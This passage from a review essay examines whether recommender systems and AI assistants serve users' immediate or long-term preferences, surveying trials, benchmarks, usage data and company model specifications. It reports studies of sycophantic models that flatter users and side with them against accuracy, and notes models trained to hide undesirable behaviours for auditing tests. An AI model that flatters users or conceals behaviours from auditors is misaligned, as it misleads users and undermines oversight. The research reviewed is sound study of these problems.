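Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that inferring a person's preferences from her behaviour depends on assumptions that the behaviour can't supply. They describe a person by a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which includes all her biases and turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both.

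Suppose that the observer can already predict everything the woman on the sofa will do. Her behaviour still fits at least three extreme explanations:

- She values exactly what she does at each moment, and always chooses what she values most.
- She values nothing, and follows a fixed routine.
- She values the opposite of what she does, and always chooses what she values least.

All three predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer can't rule any of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do in such cases, doesn't help here, because these explanations are simpler than any realistic account of human biases. Every realistic account also has a rival of about the same complexity in which her values are reversed and the planner reverses them again. They measure simplicity by the length of a computer program, which depends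 on the programming language, so they claim only that their argument holds for reasonable languages.

They conclude that designers have to add what they call normative assumptions about what people value or how they go wrong. Evans and colleagues' program, for example, assumes that people discount hyperbolically and that their real preferences are the undiscounted ones. Such assumptions can be sensible. People often agree about who is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share many of them. A designer could also ask the woman what she wants, but that assumes her answer is a better guide than her clicks.

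Even a system that knew both a person's long-term and short-term preferences would have to combine them. *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a person with one source of long-term reward and one source of short-term reward, which she discounts at different rates. Suppose the weight she gives long-term rewards falls by 1% for each day of delay, while the weight she gives short-term rewards halves. Each morning she measures delay from that day, so immediate pleasures always tempt her.

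If a system adopted the weights she has today and kept them, within ten days short-term rewards would have only about a thousandth of the weight of long-term ones, so in practice it would stop providing them. If it discounted both at the same slow rate, short-term pleasures would influence long-term plans far more than she ever let them. Armstrong's third option is to keep roughly the mix of short-term and long-term rewards her life has now but provide it more efficiently, perhaps with a little less indulgence if she would like that. Vanessa Kosoy replied that keeping today's weights is correct by definition, because anyone designing a system today would want it to follow their preferences today. But the same person would design it differently tomorrow, so under Kosoy's answer one day's preferences would override those of every later day.

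### How far ahead a user must plan to train the system

A user could also try to teach the system her preferences by refusing content she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates when this is worth the effort.

In one of Shirali's examples, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her while she works and the singer is worth 8, but she listens longer once the singer comes on. A system that maximises listening time will recommend the singer, particularly if many other listeners do prefer those songs.

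In the simplest case, one refusal is enough to show the system what kind of listener she is. She gives up 8 now and gets 10 instead of 8 from every later recommendation. If she multiplies the value of each successive recommendation by γ, accepting the singer every time is worth 8 / (1 − γ) and refusing once is worth 10γ / (1 − γ). She should refuse only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which has to be longer than

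10 / (10 − 8) = 5 recommendations.

With a shorter horizon, she accepts the singer every time and the system never changes. If the singer were worth 9, she would have to look ten recommendations ahead. She must therefore look furthest ahead when the tempting option is almost as good as the one she prefers. She then loses little each time, but the losses add up.

A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. It lets her tell the system what she wants without refusing the singer completely. If she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music, and pressing the button costs her 1 unit, the horizon she needs falls to

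(10 − (8 × 0.5 − 1)) / (10 − 8) = 3.5 recommendations.

The model assumes that the listener knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the system can accurately predict how each type of listener behaves. A real system might need many refusals before it changed, which would make it harder to train. The model also assumes that her reflective side decides whether to start each item, which is optimistic for someone scrolling late at night. People who focus most on immediate rewards would gain the most from retraining a system, but they may be the least likely to do it because they have the shortest horizons.

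### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built a system that does this for the user. They distinguish a person's actual preferences, what she is drawn to, from her ideal preferences, what she would like to be drawn to.

The researchers first collected data from 898 people, who looked at 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, participants rated how likely they were to read it now and how likely they were to save it for later. They also rated how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers set aside ten articles and trained models to predict the actual and ideal ratings for these from a person's reading and saving ratings for the other 42. At least 55% of the time, the article with the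 highest predicted rating was among the person's top three, compared with 30% by chance.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts, and the system then recommended each of them one of the ten remaining articles. Depending on random assignment, this was the article the system predicted they would most actually want to read, the one it predicted they would most ideally want to read, or one picked at random. Both kinds of tailored recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people in the two tailored groups whose predicted actual and ideal favourites differed. The actual-preference system was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, for example, and the ideal-preference system was more likely to recommend one with personal finance tips.

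| Measure (1 to 7 unless stated) | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Expected it to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
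| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All these differences are statistically significant, and Khambatta and colleagues had predicted each of them. They had also predicted that people given actual-preference articles would be more likely to read similar ones in future, but the data didn't support this.

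Participants had to read the recommended article even if they had not chosen it, which avoided a misleading comparison between two self-selected groups of readers. The benefits were similar whether or not they had chosen it. But on a real platform, people who scroll past an article get no benefit from it. An ideal-preference article, chosen 40% of the time, would have to do each reader about 30% more good to match the total effect of an article chosen 52% of the time. The choice was also unusual because the only alternative was a randomly chosen article, whereas someone browsing an ordinary feed can leave.

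The results depend on what people said in a single session, and some answers may reflect what people think they ought to say. A participant who believes that responsible adults read about personal finance may name it as her ideal and then, for the same reason, report that reading about it made her better off. There is some support for this worry because the gap between the two types of article barely changed after people read them. Beforehand, people expected ideal-preference articles to make them better off by 0.69 points more than actual-preference ones, and afterwards the gap was 0.71. They may have predicted the benefit accurately, or they may have been judging the type of article both times. The study didn't measure whether anyone later used a finance tip. The payments were hypothetical, and in a pilot study almost half the participants said they would pay nothing.

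The system was also better at identifying ideals than temptations. When the researchers simulated its recommendations using the training data, the ideal-preference article scored about 15 points higher than the actual-preference article on ideal preference, on a 100-point scale, while the actual-preference article scored only about 4 points higher on actual preference. A large platform, with far more data and millions of items, could probably find something much more tempting than the most tempting of ten news stories, and people might then find the ideal-preference option harder to choose. Because the researchers chose the ten articles by how far people's actual and ideal ratings differed, the experiment can't show how often the two conflict in an ordinary feed. This early result shows that a system can learn ideals well enough to change what people say about a recommendation, but not that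 following those ideals for months would improve anyone's life.

### Ranking posts by what users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) used tweets from participants' own feeds. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked, among other things, whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one.

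Users rated the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable guide to what people say they want from most tweets, but a poor one for political tweets.

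Milli and colleagues then re-sorted about 20 tweets per user by the user's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without such hostility, they greatly reduced it without showing users more tweets from their own side.

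This was an exploratory analysis, and nobody used the re-sorted feed. A platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets, including civil ones from the other side that users might welcome. Saying that one wants more tweets like this one is a quick judgement about a single post, so it may not express a long-term preference. A user who enjoys seeing her opponents insulted could say yes every time and still wish she spent less of her evening on politics. Morewedge and colleagues advise against relying only on stated preferences, because people often can't explain what they like. They suggest combining stated preferences with behaviour observed over longer periods.

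### Experiments on live feeds

Researchers have begun to test alternatives to engagement-based ranking on people's real feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people saw two versions of their own Twitter feed side by side, one ranked by engagement and the other by a particular value, and had to tell which was which. Users need to be able to notice such a difference to choose a ranking for themselves, but noticing it doesn't mean the value-based ranking would make them better off.

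*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. It randomly assigned them to one of five new rankings or to a control group that kept the platform's own ranking. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension between July and September 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 5,294 still had it in January 2025. The trial shows that researchers can test a ranking for months without a platform's permission. But it aimed to reduce political polarization without reducing engagement, and a feed could do both while still keeping people up as late as before. The high dropout also suggests that it would be hard to follow ordinary users long enough to see whether their lives improved.

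*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a video platform that served the average user roughly 400 videos a day. Although the researchers changed at most one in 400 recommendations, total use rose by about 2% during the week of the campaign, and use at night rose by nearly 15%. These figures can't show how many of the night viewers had meant to be asleep. Some of the increase in engagement lasted for several weeks. The recommender had also adapted to the intervention, which altered its later recommendations. Khambatta and colleagues recommended a single article, so their experiment could not detect this kind of feedback.

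## Experiments, tests and usage data on conversational assistants

A conversational assistant such as ChatGPT has an advantage over a video feed because a user can tell it that she wants to be asleep by eleven. But companies train these assistants partly on people's ratings of single replies, and a reply she rates highly at midnight may do nothing to get her to bed. Researchers have used randomised trials, tests of the models and records of ordinary use to look for a gap between what users approve of in the moment and what benefits them later.

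### Advice that people follow without feeling better

People often act on what a chatbot tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. In the hobby group, 59.5% said they had followed the model's suggestions about hobbies.

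People were not noticeably more careful about following advice when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues used language models to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. Over 60% of people reported acting on the advice even when the stakes were high.

The researchers also combined several questionnaires about mood and mental health into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than people who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was no longer detectable. People whose model had details about them followed its advice a little more often than people whose model had none (77.7% compared with 73.6%). They also felt slightly better than that group at follow-up, but no better than the hobby group.

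Talking about a problem felt a little worse than small talk at the time and made no difference afterwards, so this isn't a case of people liking something now and regretting it later. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the same was true of suggestions about hobbies. Someone who is ready to make changes may act on advice and also feel better, without the advice causing the improvement.

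Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Well-being after three weeks is also a poor measure of many long-term goals. If a man gets his blood pressure checked at a chatbot's suggestion, he will probably feel much the same next month, and any benefit may come 20 years later.

### Replies that take the user's side

The difference between what users approve of in the moment and what benefits them later is clearer in studies of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged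 the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts, then read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in a live chat with a model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

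| Experiment | Participants | Increase in feeling "in the right" | Fall in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or mechanical tone | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% | 10% |

The percentages compare people who got sycophantic replies with people who got non-sycophantic ones. The tone of the reply and its supposed source made no significant difference to either result. The 10% in the last row is about half a point on a seven-point scale.

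Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In a 2025 preprint covering two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that people rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality and that these replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often. Users may therefore have become less willing to apologise simply because they thought less about the other person's point of view.

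It is less certain that the participants' long-term preferences favoured making amends. The experiments measured intentions within minutes of the reply, not whether anybody apologised or was glad to have done so. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had judged the writer to be at fault, which is some reason to think an apology was due. But the live chats concerned ambiguous conflicts, and some participants may have owed nobody an apology. Someone who apologises too readily might benefit from hearing that she did nothing wrong. Everyone also received one kind of reply or the other, so the critical replies could have caused part of the gap by making people more contrite than they would have been on their own.

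*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial by Lujain Ibrahim and others in which people who received sycophantic advice over a longer period became less satisfied with their interactions with other people. If that result holds up, it comes closer to showing later harm than a change in intentions does.

### Wanting an assistant more while liking it less

Designers who infer preferences from behaviour usually assume that people seek out what they enjoy. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the desire to seek it out or continue it. The two normally rise and fall together, but sometimes a person wants something more and more while enjoying it less.

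In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens with chatbots. They used Llama-3.1-70B, whose internal workings outsiders can inspect and alter. They added a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity to turn relationship-seeking up or down by a chosen amount. Relationship-seeking includes expressing emotions, claiming to have had experiences, confiding in the user and showing interest in the relationship.

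One study used five versions of a model, ranging from very warm to cold and formal. In a representative sample of 2,028 British adults, each person talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They didn't find the warm versions more helpful.

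The results for wanting were different. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and people with warm versions averaged six points higher. This sadness grew over the month, while people's sense that the model understood them declined. After four weeks, people with warm versions also scored about six points higher on their inclination to seek out AI companionship in future.

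The growth in sadness is weaker evidence than it first appears. Most of it came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, and sadness also grew among people who used the cold versions. Over the month, sadness grew only about 0.6 points a week faster with the warmest version than with the unaltered model. As a check on these self-reports, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. But people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than people with cold ones.

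About 45% of participants came to like the model more and want it more, while another 23% came to want it more but like it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person will show the second pattern. When people also discuss personal matters, the estimate is one in 11.

Warm versions improved people's mood slightly after each conversation, but four weeks of use had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. Kirk and colleagues compared these results with those of a separate group who had only one conversation, and suggest that the personal conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful. This explanation is tentative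 because they hadn't randomly assigned people to one group or the other.

A company that chose between these versions by asking people to rate one conversation would pick a warm version and overestimate how much people would like it a month later. On the researchers' scale, the unaltered model scores 0 and the warmest version scores 1. People found the version at 0.5 most engaging and became most attached to it. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model scored about 0.3.

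However, wanting something more while liking it less does not by itself amount to a conflict between long-term and short-term preferences. The researchers fixed how often people talked to the model, so the trial can't show whether anyone would have used it more than they meant to, as people do with their phones. Being sad to lose the model also doesn't mean that someone wishes they had never had it.

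### Trials in which the assistant supports well-being or a plan

Other trials suggest that an assistant's effects depend partly on its purpose. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app designed to support students' well-being. It produced statistically significant but tiny improvements in loneliness and belonging (0.03 and 0.04 in standardised units). General-purpose chatbots may have failed to improve well-being in the other trials because they weren't designed to do so.

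An assistant can also change the long-term preference it is supposed to serve. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues, run once with students and once with a larger online sample, in which people spent ten days reflecting on their careers with either a GPT-4o agent or an ordinary journaling page. People who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. Commitment alone doesn't show whether the agent helped them question plans that deserved it or weakened sound plans by raising doubts. This is a mild version of the problem in Armstrong's story of the two philosophers, because a designer who asked these people about their goals after the ten days would get different answers depending on which tool they had used.

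Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. The model had access to earlier conversations for some people, to survey answers for others, and to no information about the user for a control group. How competent, useful and close the model seemed to people changed mainly because of repeated use, not personalisation. Seeking advice from the model also affected how willing people said they were to seek advice from other people. A rating after one conversation would miss these changes.

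### Tests of which preference a model serves

None of these trials set a user's stated goal against something the user wanted immediately. Kelley and Riedl (2026) did this with simulated users in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. GPT-4o wrote the 250 scenarios in their GoalPref-Bench, which cover areas such as health and finance. In one, a person wants reasons to buy something but needs to keep to a budget.

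The paper tests nine models on other tasks but reports GoalPref-Bench results for only one, Qwen3 235B. One copy of this model played the assistant and another played the user, who insisted on the immediate preference for ten rounds. A different model, GPT-4o-mini, judged after each round whether the assistant still supported the long-term goal. Kelley and Riedl compared three conditions. In the first, the assistant had no information about the user beyond the scenario. In the second, it also had a short description of the user, with details such as age, job and personality. In the third, the user drew on invented personal experience when pushing back.

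The assistant gave in more often as the rounds went on. A description of the user made no significant difference, but personal pushback significantly raised the odds of giving in, multiplying them by about 4.6 (a coefficient of 1.53 in the researchers' logistic regression). For example, an assistant that gave in to ordinary pushback 10% of the time would give in to personal pushback about 34% of the time.

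The effect of telling a model about the user seems to depend on whether the model is giving advice or arguing as an equal. When the nine models answered requests for personal advice, adding a description of the user usually made their replies more sympathetic, but also more likely to question how the user saw the problem. In debates, a description made most of the models more open to the user's opinion.

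The GoalPref-Bench result may not apply to ordinary conversations. Kelley and Riedl told the assistant the user's goal and instructed it to promote that goal, so they tested whether it would keep to its assigned role, not which preference it would favour without instructions. Real users rarely state both preferences so clearly. They may also stop after two rounds, or have better arguments than the simulated user, which was instructed to reject any advice that required effort.

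Kelley and Riedl also assume in their scoring that the long-term goal should take priority. In their instructions for writing the scenarios, they describe the goal as what the person "genuinely" wants and call satisfying the immediate preference sycophantic. Similarly, to test auditing methods in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to hide undesirable behaviours, including "impulsivity", or recommending a quick fix that does long-term harm.

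The assumption is reasonable when the goal is sound and the quick fix would defeat it, but it fails for people who restrain themselves too much. Suppose a woman's stated goal is to save as much as possible, and she badly wants a holiday she can easily afford. An assistant that encouraged her to go would fail the test, although she might be grateful ten years later. One that always recommended restraint would get a perfect score. Compromises can count as failures too, because the judge is instructed to count easier alternatives as giving in if they undermine the goal. A 15-minute walk could undermine the goal of running a marathon or be the first step towards it, depending on facts about the person that a short scenario leaves out.

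When a model has to infer a person's long-term interests, its own opinions may influence the answer. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2026) borrows a distinction from theories of political representation. A delegate votes as the people she represents would, while a trustee votes for what she judges to be in their interests. In simulated votes on American policy issues, the researchers compared models that copied people's expressed preferences with models that weighed their short-term and long-term interests.

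When the trustee models gave more weight to long-term interests, their votes moved closer to expert consensus on well-understood issues, but closer to the model's own default position on issues without clear agreement. Many private decisions also lack expert agreement. Experts agree that most adults need more than five hours of sleep, but there is no consensus on whether a particular woman should leave a dull, secure job. An assistant that claimed to speak for her long-term interests might just be giving its own view. The experiments concerned public policy, so they are only indirect evidence about personal advice.

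Whether a model chooses sooner or later rewards also depends on the wording of the prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) adapted experiments on human patience to test several models with prompts that emphasised either the present or the future. Some models designed for step-by-step reasoning chose later rewards when the prompt emphasised the future, but they only partly adjusted their choices to the person or place described. A user who mentions her plans may therefore get advice more focused on the long term than an otherwise similar user who mentions her bad day.

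### Ratings and protests from ordinary use

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model so flattering that users complained publicly, and the company withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which reflect momentary approval, to the signals it used in training. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Tests before the release had suggested that users liked the new version, although some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

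Cheng and colleagues' participants also preferred the flattering replies, so the favourable test results are unsurprising. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed. The complaints also suggest that people can tire of flattery. A user may enjoy the first compliment but find the twentieth worthless, and a test that asks her to choose between two replies measures only her early enjoyment.

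In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, the company restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure understates the model's appeal, since people with free accounts couldn't choose it.

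The protests resemble the sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured, but they aren't necessarily a sign of dependence. Some protesters argued their case for months, calmly and when they weren't using the model, which suggests a long-term preference. Some also valued the model for practical reasons, such as its writing style. Protesters aren't a representative sample of users, and their protests don't show whether GPT-4o made their lives better or worse.

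*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, analysed about 1.5 million conversations for signs of what it calls disempowerment. The term covers cases where an assistant may distort a user's beliefs about reality or her value judgements, or lead her to act against her own values. For example, someone might have Claude write her messages to her boyfriend and send them word for word. Severe cases arose in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

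Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment more favourably than average. Where the harm seemed to have actually happened, ratings fell below average if the user had acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgements against her own values. Ratings stayed above average if she had adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because she still thought it was true.

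This comes closer than the OpenAI episode to comparing approval at the time with approval afterwards. However, the researchers compared different conversations, in some of which the user mentioned what had happened since, and didn't go back to the same people later. Someone who says she regrets sending a message is also likely to rate the conversation badly, so the low ratings may partly measure the same regret again. People who were happy with the results, or who had stopped using Claude, had less reason to come back and mention them.

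### What the evidence has in common and what it omits

In both the trials of sycophantic and warm models and the usage data, people's immediate ratings favour replies that agree with them or seem fond of them, even when other measures of those replies are worse or no better. Kelley and Riedl found that a persistent user can get a model to abandon the user's long-term goal, though their users were simulated. The trial of personal advice fits less well with these findings, because people felt no better than the control group even at the start.

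No study measured whether people were better off when an assistant sided with their long-term preference. Luettgau and colleagues varied the topic of conversation, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the model agreed with the user, and Kirk and colleagues varied the model's warmth. The model tests used simulated users, so they could not show whether a person would later benefit or feel regret. Usage records include a person's goals only if the person mentions them. Khambatta and colleagues asked people about their ideals, but their experiment concerned news articles and lasted one session.

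These trials lasted weeks at most, and most long-term goals take longer. A more direct test would recruit people who want to go to bed earlier and randomly assign them one of two assistants. At midnight, one would remind them of their plan and the other would keep chatting. Measuring their sleep after a year would be fairly easy. The researchers would also have to ask which late nights people regretted missing, because an assistant that sent everyone to bed at eleven every night would score very well if sleep were the only measure.

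## Rules and proposals for which preferences an assistant should serve

Companies that build assistants have to decide what their models should do without waiting a year for a trial. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long description of how they want their models to behave, and both documents discuss users whose immediate wishes conflict with their long-term interests.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

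Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude to read. Anthropic published it on 21 January 2026 and uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to consider a user's request, the goal behind it and any standards the user would take for granted. It also wants Claude to respect the user's autonomy and care about their wellbeing, which includes giving weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests".

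Anthropic illustrates autonomy with a programmer who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude may say so, but should then try to fix it the way she wants. Anthropic illustrates wellbeing with a user who mentions that her boss will fire her if she can't fix her code. Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Neither example involves a user whose own preferences conflict.

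Anthropic comes closer to such a conflict when it discusses engagement and reliance. It says technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, and that Claude shouldn't do this. People should return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not out of compulsion. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

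This test can favour the wrong preference, because people can endorse a bad standard on reflection, as the man ashamed of his attraction to men did. Claude also has to predict what a person would endorse. Anthropic tries to limit this guesswork by telling Claude not to assume too much about what users "really" want and to ask when a request is ambiguous. Anthropic regards moralising and paternalism as disrespectful, and calls the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one".

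Anthropic generally prefers to leave such questions to Claude's judgement. It worries that a rigid rule, such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations, could teach the model to care more about protecting itself than about the user. But it accepts that judgement is less predictable than a rule, which is a drawback for someone who wants help keeping a resolution. The woman on the sofa can't be sure that Claude will mention the time at midnight, so she can't rely on it as she could on a timer lock.

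### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible. The new version includes human agency among its values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That goal could justify more intervention than the older one, since people sometimes choose better after an interruption. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

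In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against optimising for immediate approval and against privately deciding what a user "really" wants, which would substitute the model's judgement for hers. OpenAI wants the model to consider how she might respond if she had relevant information or time to think. If she is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can help her consider whether she would regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has made.

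The assistant can therefore raise a concern based on a prediction about her reflective preferences, but it can't overrule her on that basis. Anthropic's example of the programmer ends similarly. The companies' general principles differ less here than their wording suggests, but OpenAI also has a specific rule for users who ask the model to restrain them.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes OpenAI's example of a user who has told ChatGPT not to let her order sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once, then order it if she confirms that she wants to make an exception. If she asks for cupcakes for her child's class, it should order them without asking. Mowshowitz adds that if she acknowledges her earlier instruction when she asks for the cake, the model should order it without checking, because her later instruction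 overrides her earlier one.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't fully reflect the new text, and Anthropic says something similar about Claude. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against their developers' earlier rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time. The study mainly used a model from each company to judge that company's replies, which may have made the scores too high. The models are also old, and both companies have since rewritten their rules, so the study can't show how well today's assistants handle a request for sweets.

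### Proposals from researchers

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind, treats alignment as a relationship among an assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of these at another's expense. For instance, an assistant that prolongs a conversation to raise revenue favours its developer over its user. This definition helps identify conflicts of interest, but it doesn't settle which of the user's own preferences should count.

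One of the dilemmas Hannah Rose Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) is between a person's present self, who may want comfort or a quick answer, and her future self, who may benefit from more effort. They don't think an assistant can resolve this by looking up a fixed set of preferences, because a long relationship with an assistant may change what the person wants. They also want to protect autonomy and human relationships, so an assistant that improved someone's future by secretly steering her would not meet their standard.

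Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who she is, and abstract values. All four can change, partly because of the tools she uses and even how someone asks her what she wants. They therefore treat alignment as controlling an assistant's influence over how preferences develop. In their view, changes in preferences should be coherent, based on good information, and endorsed by the person on reflection, and the assistant shouldn't manipulate her or reduce her ability to act.

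Kanwal and Tran's proposal would cover the career trial in which talking to an assistant left people less committed to their plans. A developer who followed it would ask how the assistant caused that change, as well as whether people liked the conversations. But the proposal's criteria can conflict. If a woman learns something true about a career she has planned for ten years and begins to doubt it, her preferences may become less coherent for a while.

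In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) are more concerned with losses that a user may not notice. They define alignment myopia as a focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. An assistant can reduce a person's mental effort today but weaken her critical thinking over time, or relieve her loneliness but make her less tolerant of friction with other people. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. The losses can extend beyond the user, for example if many people contribute less to shared knowledge because they rely on an assistant for answers.

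These harms don't always involve a preference conflict. A doctor may never have thought about whether she wants to keep a skill that the software is weakening. An assistant then has no stated goal to appeal to, and warning her about the loss would be safer than assuming she wants to prevent it. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training methods aren't the only cause of these harms and that carefully designed assistants can help people learn. The evidence supports looking for long-term harms, but it doesn't show that making an assistant less convenient would usually prevent them.

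Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the most practical proposal. They want companies to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being. The user would also pick a role for the assistant. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks with her, and a coach challenges her when it matters. A coach would have to explain its objections briefly, and she could overrule them.

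Making the mode optional answers much of the charge of paternalism. The proposal's comparison with a good parent who doesn't give in to every request for sweets is a weaker answer, because an adult hasn't given an assistant a parent's authority. Its comparison with a mentor is closer because people choose their mentors. However, the people who would benefit most from the mode may never turn it on. In the phone experiment, most people who received guidance in setting limits kept using them, which suggests that companies should at least make the mode easy to find.

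A role chosen at the start can also stop being suitable. Anderson and colleagues describe a press report about a man whose speculative late-night chat with an assistant turned into days of continuous engagement, while his sleep and eating deteriorated. The assistant kept the same enthusiastic tone even when he asked it to check whether his ideas made sense. A user in that state may need the assistant to slow down even if he hasn't selected "coach" from a menu.

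### Training on hindsight judgements

Anderson and colleagues want training to reward results such as less regret and steady progress towards goals. These take time to appear, and by then it may be hard to tell which reply helped. If a user falls out with her sister in June, the cause might be advice she received in March, one of a hundred later conversations or nothing the assistant said.

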